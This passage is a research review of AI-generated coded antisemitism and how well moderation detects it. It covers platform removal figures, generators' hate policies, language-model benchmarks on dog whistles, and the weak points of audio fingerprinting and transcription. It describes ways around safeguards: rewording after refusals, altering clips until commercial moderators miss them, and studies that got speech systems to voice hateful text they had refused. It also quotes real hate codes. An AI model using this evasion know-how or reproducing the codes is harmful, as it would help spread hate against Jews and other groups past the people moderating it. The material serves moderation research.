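### Coded and open posts in CyberWell's collection

Songs have to appeal to many people to reach a chart, so a search of the charts would probably miss most codes. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) looks at ordinary posts instead. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated posts published between January 2025 and February 2026 that its analysts had judged antisemitic. Most came from video platforms, and the figures cover pictures as well as sound.

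| Platform | Posts | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |

The post counts are calculated from the percentages in CyberWell's report. The platforms removed 63.5 percent of the posts. CyberWell says those that stayed online were typically implicit and relied on coded language, humour, stereotypes or disclaimers such as "#satire".

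The removal rates partly support this. Platforms removed 87 percent of the 102 posts that glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews. For the other 205 posts, the rate works out at about 52 percent. But platforms generally treat violent content more strictly than other hate, coded or not, and the 205 included open Holocaust denial. Removal also depended on the platform. Of the 112 posts left up, 61 were on YouTube or X, which removed few of the posts in the collection.

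CyberWell's staff searched partly by keyword, so the collection probably contains few codes that they did not already know. CyberWell also reports rule-breaking posts to several of these platforms as a trusted partner, which may have raised the removal rates. Removal often came late, and the posts had more than 30 million views in total.

The most prominent song in the collection, "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", was openly hostile. Somebody made it with Suno during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and it spread from a single creator to all the major platforms. It celebrates the bombing of Israel as a punishment and addresses its targets as "you Jews". The song got through because the filter was weak, not because its meaning was hidden. A list of banned words might have missed it because "Jews" is not a slur, but a classifier that read whole sentences should have caught it.

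CyberWell also discusses another AI-generated audio clip, which it does not count among the 307 posts. The clip claims that Israel carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nearly 60,000 TikTok videos used it, many of them about games such as Minecraft and Roblox. The claim is explicit, but many people who reused the clip may have paid little attention to it. If so, users can spread explicit hate unwittingly, much as they spread coded hate.

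CyberWell's best example of coded speech is a fake television report with 162,300 likes on Instagram. Its AI-generated presenters ask pizza workers how long they would need to bake six million pizzas. The number refers to the Jews the Nazis murdered, and the question implies that the Holocaust was impossible. Taken literally, it is a question about baking time, and a video generator could easily have produced it as harmless comedy. But the presenters also dismiss historical facts as "lies", so the report is only partly coded. CyberWell had the finished video but not the prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether the prompts evaded the generator's filter or the filter allowed the subject.

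In other posts, the generator may never have received the full message. One TikTok video shows an AI-generated squirrel in Orthodox Jewish dress stealing from a bank to the tune of "Hava Nagila", a traditional Jewish song. If the user added the music afterwards, a check inside the generator could have examined only the visuals.

Researchers can judge a generator's understanding much better when they choose the prompts themselves. ADL did this with four video generators, according to Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*. The best one refused 60 percent of the hateful prompts, and the worst refused none. One prompt asked for a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood, and three of the four tools produced results. That image is openly hateful, so the overall refusal rates do not show how well the tools handled hidden meanings.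 A test of music generators would need matching prompts that express the same idea openly and in code.

### How much AI music adds to extremism

Pieslak, who studies the culture of extremist movements, responded cautiously to ADL's claim that extremists had "weaponized" Suno. In *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*, written in late 2024, he found that interest in AI music came almost entirely from unorganised far-right users on a few websites. Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, had two discussions of AI music, one between two people and the other among three. A Suno song whose title suggested that Hitler might have been right had 158 plays. Pieslak also thought Suno was fairly good at blocking violent and hateful lyrics.

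Pieslak doubted that organised groups would ever adopt AI-generated music as their own. Extremists value songs partly because they come from people who share their cause, and AI cannot offer that connection. For jihadi groups, he argued, official propaganda made by AI could even be dangerous, because the group would look illegitimate if it were found out.

His description of the audience is now out of date. "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv" and the Dutch asylum song each reached far more people than the songs he examined. Even in 2024, Lopes found much more activity on 4chan than Pieslak found on Stormfront, although activity among people who make songs for a forum is not evidence of a wider audience. The argument about authenticity also has an exception, a dance track promoting "remigration" that the AfD's youth wing released with an AI-generated video of migrants being deported while blond people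 celebrate. "Remigration" is one of the three codes that Boholm and colleagues tracked on Swedish forums, but the video left little doubt about its meaning.

Pieslak's argument about influence is stronger. None of these sources measured whether an AI song changed a listener's views. Lopes quotes users who say they now listen only to AI songs they made themselves, but people who make racist songs for 4chan are probably already committed to racist views. He also cites a Guardian report that Suno songs in Facebook groups may have contributed to the 2024 British riots, which had many other causes. An experiment could test for influence by comparing people who hear a song with people who hear the same message as plain speech, or no message.

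A stronger reason for concern is that generators make hateful songs easier and cheaper to produce. Making one used to require musicians, or at least someone who could sing and record. Lopes found users setting the same lyrics to rock, country, pop and classical music so that listeners could choose a style they liked. Suno can also generate vocals in more than 50 languages. Each version is a new recording, so an audio fingerprint of the first may not match it. Users can also learn from refusals by changing the wording and trying again, since each attempt takes little effort. Generators could therefore make moderation harder even if AI songs are no more persuasive than human ones.

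### What providers prohibit and check

Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026), updated in August, ban hate speech, credible threats of violence, terrorism, deceptive audio and unauthorised use of a real person's voice. The company looks for violations using automated systems, user reports and its own staff. It can remove songs, warn users, and suspend or ban accounts, and users can appeal.

Suno says much less about how it recognises hate. Its *Safety Center* mentions safeguards in the generation process, but the only checks it describes compare what users submit with existing recordings and lyrics to prevent copying. These checks might block an upload of the hook from "L'amour toujours", regardless of what it suggests to neo-Nazis, but a coded phrase in a new song would pass. CyberWell complains more generally that AI companies ban hate in broad terms, ignore coded forms and publish little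 about how they enforce their rules.

User reports are also unlikely to expose many coded songs. According to Suno, new songs are available only through a link unless the maker publishes them. The first listeners may be sympathisers, who have no reason to report them. Outsiders who hear the songs later may miss the coded meaning.

Udio's *Answers to common usage questions* used to leave users responsible for following the rules of any service where they shared their music. In October 2025 the company settled a lawsuit with Universal Music, and songs made on Udio now have to stay inside its app, according to Bloomberg's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025). The restriction was also about copyright, but it means a song like Butterbro's could no longer go straight from Udio to Spotify and the charts. Lopes says most mainstream generators ban hate in their terms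 of service.

Speech providers have similar rules. Typecast's *Usage policy* forbids content that promotes hatred on grounds such as race, religion and disability. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated in October, covers both what users submit and the audio they receive, and counts failed attempts to break the rules as violations. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarizes an earlier version from the same year in *Violence and Harassment Content Prohibition* and reports that it banned hate speech against protected groups.

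ElevenLabs also promises to consider the content's purpose and context. This suits dog whistles better than a word list does, but a speech provider often has little context. It may have the user's earlier requests, but it cannot see the video in which a clip will appear or the comments underneath. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page says the company uses AI classifiers and human reviewers and blocks the cloning of celebrities and other high-risk voices. Such a block might prevent a new English speech in Hitler's voice, whatever the words, but not a coded phrase in the voice of an ordinary newsreader.

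The company concedes that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users and miss malicious ones. Even open hate can get through. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) got commercial speech systems to speak hateful text that the systems had mostly refused.

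## How language models handle coded words

A generator's filter and a platform's classifier usually judge text, whether it is a prompt, lyrics or a transcript, and large language models increasingly do this work. A model that reads the lyrics about teaching "globalists" a lesson might never have learned that antisemites use the word for Jews. Or it might have learned this but be unable to tell whether a particular singer means Jews or supporters of free trade. And if antisemites switched to another word last month, the model would have to discover the new code on its own.

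Language models are fairly good at explaining a coded word with some help, less reliable at judging whether a writer is using one, and poor at discovering codes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tested these abilities separately.

### Explaining a code

The earliest large test is now mostly of historical interest. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the hidden meanings of the dog whistles in their glossary. They put each term into 12 prompts, which either gave one of five definitions of a dog whistle or gave none, and either did or did not include the word "secretly" as a hint. Mendelsohn then read all 5,760 answers and counted how many contained the hidden meaning:

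| Prompt | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned many codes in training but rarely produced their hidden meanings without a hint. It gave at least one correct answer for 80.3 percent of the dog whistles. That figure overstates how well the model did, because a user who didn't know the code could not have told which answers were right.

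A platform can include a definition of dog whistles in its instructions to the model, so 8.5 percent is probably too pessimistic for moderation. But every prompt named the suspicious term, which a moderation system has to find itself.

GPT-3 gave the right meaning in 56.0 percent of its answers about formal political codes, compared with 29.4 percent for informal online ones. The gap was wider when it had to come up with examples itself. It produced 69.4 percent of the formal codes in the glossary and 12.9 percent of the online ones. It did worst on transphobic codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that many were too recent to appear often in its training text, and that others were emojis that people put in their profiles rather than their posts.

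In a 2023 test, GPT-4 interpreted a handful of real messages. It explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city" correctly. Another message contained an innocent-looking question that white supremacists use because part of it sounds like a Nazi slogan. GPT-4 correctly concluded that the message hinted at white supremacy, but it missed the phrase and made up a different reason. The code depended entirely on pronunciation, and GPT-4 had only the spelling. A moderator who looked only at its conclusion would have counted this answer as a success.

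### Two forums with different codes

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, ran a larger test on the language of two extremist forums. One was Stormfront. The other was Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves "involuntarily celibate". The researchers asked Llama 3.3, a model that Meta released in December 2024, to define terms that experts had confirmed as in-group language. Specialists in the two groups then graded 2,400 of its definitions.

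The simplest prompt contained only the term and a definition of in-group language. A longer one added the forum's name, its ideology and examples of what counts as in-group language. Two others also included one or ten posts in which forum members had used the term.

On Incels, the share of correct definitions rose from 44.7 percent with the simplest prompt to 90.3 percent with the instructions and ten posts. On Stormfront, one post helped a great deal, but ten were hardly better, and Llama 3.3 still got only 73.5 percent right.

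Incels build new words from a small stock of parts, so someone who knows the ending "-cel" can guess that a "tallcel" is a tall incel. Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, and reading more posts doesn't help much if none of them spells the acronym out. In one example, Llama 3.3 recognised a greeting between Klansmen but interpreted the letters at the end as a motto about loyalty and safety instead of "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

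The recurring word parts probably explain less of this gap than they seem to. They helped models recognise a word as incel language, but Llama 3.3 defined words with these parts about as well as other incel words. It sometimes took "-cel" to mean that a person excels at something. Stormfront's acronyms and symbols are therefore a better explanation for the difference in definitions, though de Kock and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis.

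Many of the incel terms are also not dog whistles, because they are invented words with no ordinary meaning to conceal the coded one. The model had more trouble with words that do have an ordinary meaning. In one post, it translated an everyday word that incels use for suicide as if it meant forming a romantic relationship. Extra posts could also mislead the model. For a transphobic meme about helicopters, all ten posts happened to be about real helicopters.

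The 90.3 percent is therefore a good estimate of how well a model can learn a group's vocabulary when it has access to the group's own posts. Moderators can collect such posts from a public forum once they know where to look, but a music generator that receives a line of lyrics from a stranger usually has no comparable context.

Llama 3.3 occasionally refused to define a term on the grounds that it was hateful, mainly when the prompt did not mention research. De Kock and colleagues point to a related problem in training. Developers often remove toxic text from the training data so that a model will not repeat it, but the model then has fewer chances to learn what the text means. When the researchers trained a smaller classifier on the forum posts, the Stormfront posts improved its detection of hate against immigrants, and the Incels posts improved its detection of misogyny. The researchers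 suggest using separate models to generate text and to monitor it.

### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

Knowing what a code can mean is not enough to tell whether a given writer means it. In Mendelsohn and colleagues' test of Perspective API, hateful sentences scored as less toxic when they used racist, antisemitic or transphobic dog whistles. But the score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, so if most readers would notice nothing wrong with a dog whistle, a low score is arguably accurate. A classifier trained on ordinary readers' judgements will tend to miss the codes those readers miss.

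The sentence templates in that test were also unusual because they were openly hostile. Someone who wanted deniability would probably phrase the rest of the sentence more carefully. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google is now retiring Perspective API.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* describes a test with more natural examples. Half of its 100 texts contained a coded use, a quarter contained a dog whistle term in its ordinary sense, and the rest had no such term. Four models had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and define it. Sixty-two online workers did the same tasks, choosing the terms and definitions from lists. These are the F1 scores for the workers and the two best models, which had a few examples in their prompts:

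| Task | Online workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog whistle present? | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Which words are the dog whistle? | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| What does it mean? | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Both models did much better than the workers, who held a range of political views but may not have been typical of the public. This result does not fit the simple guess that an AI system will understand a coded message as an out-group listener would. The test included no group of insiders or experts, so we can't tell how the models compare with the in-group.

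The models' scores fell as the tasks became harder. Models often correctly classified a text as containing a dog whistle but identified other provocative words as the dog whistle. This may not matter if the system only has to pass the text to a human moderator, but a wrong explanation could persuade the moderator to dismiss a correct flag.

In another test, the researchers told the models which code to look for. Each model received a dog whistle, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and had to pick out the coded uses. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 responded well to this kind of prompt, but Gemini and an open model called Mixtral did not. The researchers then used GPT-4 in this way to build a large collection of examples:

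1. They searched Reddit comments and the Congressional Record for the terms in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, which produced about seven million matches.
2. They drew a random sample of about 100,000 matches.
3. They had GPT-4 label the sampled texts three times.
4. They kept only the texts that GPT-4 had labelled as coded all three times.

The result was 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles, about four-fifths of them from Reddit. In a preliminary test on 13 dog whistles, the method's precision was 95.7 percent. When the researchers checked 400 of the finished examples by hand, precision was 85.3 percent. Some apparent errors were coded uses whose meaning differed from the glossary's. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle about Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. If those uses count as correct, precision rises to 89.4 percent.

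Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. For example, a member of Congress warned that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism was becoming a war on Islam.

The preliminary test was probably too easy. It included only examples on which both annotators agreed, so it would have left out many borderline cases. Coded uses may also have been more common in the test than in the full sample, and precision falls when coded uses are rare, as in Clara's case.

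GPT-4 kept about one text in six, and nobody has checked how many of the others were coded, so the method's recall on the full sample is unknown. Requiring three identical answers also discards doubtful cases, which suits researchers who want clean examples, but a platform would have to worry more about the coded texts the method missed.

Safety measures sometimes made two of the models unusable. Mixtral declined some of the tasks, and Google's software blocked some of Gemini's answers even after the researchers had turned off its adjustable hate and harassment filters.

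### Tests of more recent models

All of these models are now old. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts. They collected 1,400 TikTok captions between March and May 2026 and took the rest from the social network Bluesky a few months earlier. They studied disguised expressions of any kind, including ones for drugs, sex and self-harm, rather than hate in particular. Two annotators found at least one such expression in 44.8 percent of the posts.

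Firoozfar and colleagues sorted the disguises into 11 classes by how a reader recovers the meaning. They then tested whether a description of these classes in the prompt made the models more accurate:

| Model | Correct without the classes | Correct with the classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% |

A program that always answered "no" would have been right about 55 percent of the time. The description mostly helped the models find more disguised expressions, but also led them to mark more innocent ones. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend using the description for a first screening rather than automatic removal. A less complete list of classes could lower accuracy, since GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate with either of two older lists than with none.

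With the full description, GPT-5.4 flagged 94 percent of the 151 posts that contained altered spellings, but only 71 percent of the 128 posts in which an existing expression had acquired a new meaning, the lowest share for any class. This second class is the closest to dog whistles, because the expression looks normal and a reader has to have learned its second meaning. Given the number of posts, the gap is unlikely to be chance. However, some posts used more than one kind of disguise, and the model may have flagged a few of them because of a disguise from another class.

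This is good evidence that GPT-5.4, a recent model, still detects ordinary words with a second meaning less reliably than misspellings. It flagged most posts of both kinds, which is evidence against a more pessimistic view of its ability to detect them. However, a flag does not show that the model identified the hidden meaning.

A second benchmark from 2026 uses codes that depend on sound. Chinese-speaking customers sometimes hide complaints in Google Maps reviews so that the business will not understand them. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, explain one such code. The Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the Chinese words for "newspaper" and "eat", so the reviewer writes "newspaper eat" in English. A Chinese speaker can work back to the complaint, but a restaurant owner who speaks only English cannot.

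Wan and colleagues gave several models the definition of coded language and some examples, then asked them which reviews contained it. DeepSeek V3.2 had an F1 score of 0.78, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.77 and GPT-5-mini 0.74. Two smaller open models scored 0.56 and 0.46.

DeepSeek V3.2 also had to name the type of code in each review. Its F1 score was 0.74 for strings of gibberish but 0.47 for sound-alikes that were themselves ordinary phrases. The second score may be low partly because the model confused these phrases with a separate class of sound-alikes that have no ordinary meaning. Even so, it is consistent with GPT-5.4's trouble with familiar expressions.

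Firoozfar and colleagues tried their own prompts on 800 of these Chinese reviews, about half of them coded. Without a list of classes, GPT-5.4 classified 58 percent correctly, not much better than guessing. With the list, its accuracy rose to 70 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 72 to 81 percent. So a platform can't assume that a newer model will handle a new language without help.

Real reviews contain far fewer codes than either benchmark. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews containing Chinese characters and found codes in 19 (0.35 percent), compared with about 12 percent of the reviews in their benchmark. If DeepSeek V3.2 made errors at the same rates on the restaurant reviews, its precision would fall from 77 percent to about 8 percent. Its actual precision would probably be higher, because the benchmark includes innocent reviews that the researchers chose for their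 resemblance to coded ones.

### Background knowledge and inference

Complaints about food are easier to study than hate, but a reviewer who hides a complaint isn't targeting a group of people. Most tests involving hate mix coded messages with open ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews and Israel, 17 percent of which human annotators had judged antisemitic. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.66 when it labelled each tweet 30 times and the majority label was used. Flagging every tweet as antisemitic would have scored 0.29.

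That result required a detailed prompt that told the model to break the tweet down, look for sarcasm, quotations and coded language, and consider whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it. The model then had to compare the tweet with a widely used definition of antisemitism and consider the writer's attitude to Jews. This prompt raised the best model's F1 score by 0.09 over simpler prompts, and a smaller Llama model's by 0.13 over a prompt that only told it to think step by step.

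Adding the definition's list of examples to the simpler prompts did not reliably help. Most models might even have done slightly better with the guided prompt if it had left out the comparison with the definition. Patel and colleagues also found that models tended to react to single offensive words, even when the writer was only quoting them.

Halevy and colleagues had more success with definitions. They gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model short reports of antisemitic incidents and asked what kind of incident each one was. Category definitions helped most with incidents that involved rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while labelled examples were more useful for physical acts such as assault. Without definitions, GPT-4o did not recognise one of the incidents as antisemitic. These results may differ from Patel and colleagues' because each definition described one type of incident, whereas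 the long policy text covered everything at once. The tasks also differed, since a news report usually explains what happened and a tweet often doesn't.

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) suggests why no single kind of help works for all indirect hate. Some messages depend on a fact the reader has to know, while others, such as sarcastic ones, require the reader to draw an inference. A model that tries to reason its way to a missing fact may invent one, as GPT-4 did with the phrase that sounded like a Nazi slogan. Looking up facts for a sarcastic message can obscure the sarcasm with irrelevant information.

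A model that has learned common stereotypes might infer what the dog whistle "inner city" suggests to a prejudiced listener, just as Khoo thinks people do. When a code word is an arbitrary substitute, the model needs an explanation of the code or enough examples of its use.

Results in other languages can be far worse. *ParsHate* (2026) reports on a Llama 3 model trained specifically to detect hate in Persian. Its F1 scores, out of 100, were 2 on indirect hate that relied on cultural or historical references, 4 on sarcasm and figurative language, and 5 on other indirect forms. Hate that relied on cultural or historical references made up 48 percent of the indirect hate in the dataset.

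*ParsHate* attributes the lowest score to the model's lack of knowledge about Iranian events and people. This explanation is plausible, but the model failed almost completely on all three types, so the small differences between them are weak evidence for it. The model also missed a post comparing people like the Iranian politician Zarif to dogs wagging their tails for the United States. *ParsHate* explains that this is a strong insult in Iran, but most readers elsewhere would recognise it as an insult too.

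A model that recognises hate may still respond to it poorly. For ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six chatbots between August and October 2025. Chatbots scored higher if they refused antisemitic requests and explained why, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

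These scores are weak evidence of whether a chatbot understands code words, because it could understand a code perfectly and still write what the user wanted. They are more relevant to generators, which have to refuse a request as well as understand it. The chatbots did worst when ADL asked them to summarise documents. Some added arguments for the hateful theory without indicating that it was harmful.

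### Discovering codes that nobody has listed

Every test so far used codes or posts that people had already identified. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for the harder task of discovery. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest.

FETCH! uses three collections of posts. The easiest has about 16,000 Reddit posts from *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, all of which contain a dog whistle. The next has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a far-right alternative to Twitter. The most realistic has seven million tweets, about one million of which contain a term from the glossary.

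Human moderators would have to check whatever a system found, so Sasse and colleagues used a score that gives precision more weight than recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Earlier methods look for words that are used like known codes. One compares the words that usually appear around a candidate with those around a known code. Another blanks out a known code and has a language model predict other words that could fill the gap. The best of these methods scored 5.9 percent on Reddit and less than 3 percent on Gab and Twitter.

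Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, starts from whole posts instead of single words:

1. A program converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. For every post that contains a known code, EarShot finds the most similar other post, which may contain a code that is not on the list.
3. In the direct version, a language model reads these similar posts and lists any dog whistles in them.
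4. In the keyword version, a classifier or language model instead throws out posts that do not appear to contain hate or a dog whistle, and another program extracts the most important words from the rest.

The table gives the best result for each version, in percent:

| Collection | Version | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Direct | 20.3 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| Reddit | Keyword | 14.9 | 13.5 | 14.6 |
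| Gab | Direct | 3.0 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Gab | Keyword | 14.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Twitter | Direct | 0.9 | 60.3 | 1.2 |
| Twitter | Keyword | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |

On Twitter, the direct version found most of the missing codes, but a moderator would have had to read more than 100 suggestions for each correct one. The keyword version was right in one of every ten suggestions but found only about two codes. The Reddit results are much better, largely because every post there contained a dog whistle, so EarShot did not have to find the relevant posts first.

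Sasse and colleagues used small open models from 2023 and 2024 because other researchers could run them cheaply. A current model would probably write better lists, but it would still depend on the search to find the right posts.

The scores could also be too low or too high. If EarShot found a real dog whistle that was missing from the glossary, the benchmark counted it as a mistake, which understates precision. But the published glossary may have been in the language models' training data, which would inflate recall.

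EarShot's mistakes suggest why dog whistles are hard to discover. The keyword version usually relied on a hate-speech classifier to choose posts, and such classifiers tend to discard posts that look innocent, including those where a dog whistle has worked. On Gab, this version mostly returned open slurs, while the older method based on neighbouring words found some subtler codes. None of the systems found emoji dog whistles or terms such as "Federal Reserve", which antisemites use as a code but which nearly always refers to the American central bank.

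EarShot mostly returned terms that had been familiar for years, although it found a few recent ones on Reddit. This fits the prediction that outsiders will do worst on new codes, but Sasse and colleagues give only examples and did not measure how recall varied with the age of a term.

de Kock and colleagues made the task easier by starting with a shortlist. They used a statistical method to pick 3,050 words from each forum whose patterns of use suggested that they mattered to the group. Seven open models then judged whether each word was in-group language. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 score of 0.80 on Incels and 0.64 on Stormfront. Without the words built from familiar parts, its score on Incels fell to 0.71.

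Adding example posts to the prompt made most models find more of the in-group words but also mistake more ordinary words for them. de Kock and colleagues think this may be because the prompt said the posts came from an extremist forum. A human could make the same mistake, since almost any unfamiliar word looks suspicious on Stormfront.

A shortlist like this could save moderators a lot of reading. But someone has to choose the forum first, so the method will not find a code spreading only in private chats or in the comments under a popular song.

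## What audio moderation loses at each step

Those tests gave language models written posts. A moderation system usually has to transcribe audio first, and it may lose the coded part before the text reaches a language model.

In a hypothetical ten-second video, a man talks over the hook from "L'amour toujours", which he has altered slightly. He uses a phrase that a far-right group recognises and everyone else takes literally. The platform compares the recording with its bank of banned sounds, transcribes the speech and runs a classifier on the transcript. It may also analyse the sound directly.

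### Matching the recording

Some audio fingerprinting tools pick out the most prominent frequencies at each moment and store the pattern they form. Others, which *POLARIS* (2026) calls neural methods, turn each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, then search a database for the most similar lists.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available tools on altered audio. They searched an index of 6,350 recordings and counted how often the right one came first:

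| Tool | Five-second excerpt | Simulated re-recording | Small change of pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromaprint | 100% | 45% | 1% |
| audfprint | 92% | 85% | 7% |
| NMFP | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Five seconds of audio were usually enough for a match, so a platform with the full far-right song in its database could probably match the wordless intro that TikTok users shared. Talking over the music might not prevent a match. When other music played just as loudly, audfprint and NMFP still identified about nine in ten recordings, though NMFP identified only about half as many with a different set of background tracks.

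All three tools failed after a small pitch change, but newer tools can handle one. In *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026) tested GraFPrint on speech recordings. It found about 98 percent of them after pitch changes, while audfprint found almost none after the same changes. *PeakNetFP* (2025) presents a fingerprint that can still work after large tempo changes, but notes that short, heavily edited excerpts are very hard to identify. Platforms run their own systems, so their error rates could be quite different.

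Speech is harder to match than music. In loud background noise, GraFPrint identified 60 percent of speech recordings, compared with 98 percent in an earlier test on music. Altwlkany and colleagues also found that when another tool failed on pitch-shifted speech, it returned the right speaker 30 percent of the time but never the right words. A fingerprint of one man saying a coded phrase would therefore be of little use for finding other people who say it, and might match his innocent videos instead.

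Most of these tools store details of a particular recording, so they may miss a new performance of the same tune, such as the organ version of D'Agostino's "L'amour toujours" in the penguin meme. Kazempourradi and colleagues also tried CLAP, a model that describes what a clip sounds like in general. It found 91 percent of the recordings after the change of pitch, but only 17 percent after they added moderate noise.

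### Turning sound into text

Transcription keeps the words but discards the melody and tone of voice, and often the timing. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) notes that the goal of transcription is often to capture what a speaker intended to say, with hesitations treated as errors to remove. A speaker who pauses before "cosmopolitan" to signal a coded meaning may therefore get the same transcript as someone using the word to describe a city.

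Speech recognisers sometimes invent text for clips that contain no speech, so a classifier could be judging words that nobody said. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) includes such invented text in its list of dictation failures.

Singing causes many more errors. *HeartMuLa* (2026) reports error rates of about 16 to 40 percent on songs for the largest version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, even after software had separated the voice from the accompaniment. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) examined 200 errors by its best model and found that about a quarter replaced a word with a similar-sounding one that had a different meaning, such as "pity" with "money". With this many errors, a system can miss open hate as well as codes, which may be one reason the violent Kreuzberg remix stayed on TikTok for so long.

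The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

A recogniser that gets one word wrong in a 200-word speech has an error rate of 0.5 percent, which is an excellent score even if that word was the only coded one. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) makes the same point about names and technical terms, which often carry much of a sentence's meaning but hardly affect the overall error rate.

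Rare words are also the ones recognisers most often get wrong. In *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025), a basic research system misrecognised 58.8 percent of rare words, compared with 1.35 percent of the most common ones. According to *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026), a recogniser may leave a rare word out or replace it with a more common word that sounds similar.

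Mistranscription is mainly a problem for invented code words. A speech recogniser could easily mistranscribe "tallcel", a term from the incel forum. "Inner city" and "well, well, well" consist of common words, so the recogniser will probably transcribe them correctly.

Other codes depend on a slight mispronunciation. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) examined how WhisperX, a system based on Whisper, transcribed 5,300 slips of the tongue in podcasts. When a speaker mispronounced a word, WhisperX wrote the intended word 81 percent of the time and kept the mispronunciation 2 percent of the time. This could help a moderator by restoring a slur that someone had deliberately mispronounced. But if a speaker distorted an innocent word to hint at the name of a group, the same correction would remove the hint. The study tested only accidental slips,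 and deliberate distortions may differ from them.

A platform can give some speech recognisers a list of unusual words to expect. This should reduce errors on code words the platform already knows, but it will not help with new ones.

### Judging the transcript

Some systems judge audio entirely by its words. *Forgive or Forget* (Pal, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for audio search engines that transcribes the returned clips, scores the transcripts with a toxicity classifier and removes clips whose transcripts are toxic. On one dataset, the filter raised the share of non-toxic clips among the top ten results from 45–65 percent to 84–89 percent, depending on the search engine. The approach evidently works on open abuse, but the classifier would have no text to score for a tune without words.

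The text classifier may add errors of its own. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial text moderation services rely too heavily on group names. They flagged harmless text that mentioned a group and missed hateful text that referred to one by a term they did not recognize. If a speaker uses a code word for a group, even a correct transcript may lack the names these services rely on.

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, found that language models can tolerate a certain amount of transcription error, depending on the type. But their tests covered tasks such as summarising a conversation, where one sentence can often make up for a mistake in another. If a message depends on one coded word, and that word is transcribed wrongly or left out, the rest of the transcript may not make up for it.

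The losses also compound. If a recogniser transcribes 80 percent of coded phrases correctly and a classifier detects 70 percent of those, the system finds 56 percent of the phrases. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 80 percent, unless it could work out the phrases that the recogniser got wrong.

### Commercial systems and altered clips

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, measured how often commercial systems fail when someone disguises a clip. They first studied 2,000 altered clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, and identified 14 kinds of alteration. Some change the basic sound signal, others combine several such changes into an effect, and a few change how the speaker says the words. The test then had four steps:

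1. The researchers used synthetic voices to turn abusive, pornographic and spam texts into speech.
2. They submitted the clips to each system and kept the ones it flagged.
3. They altered the flagged clips.
4. They submitted the altered clips and counted how many the system now missed.

| System | Language | Altered clips missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | English | 18.3% |
| Gladia | English | 38.6% |
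| Nextdata | Chinese | 16.7% |
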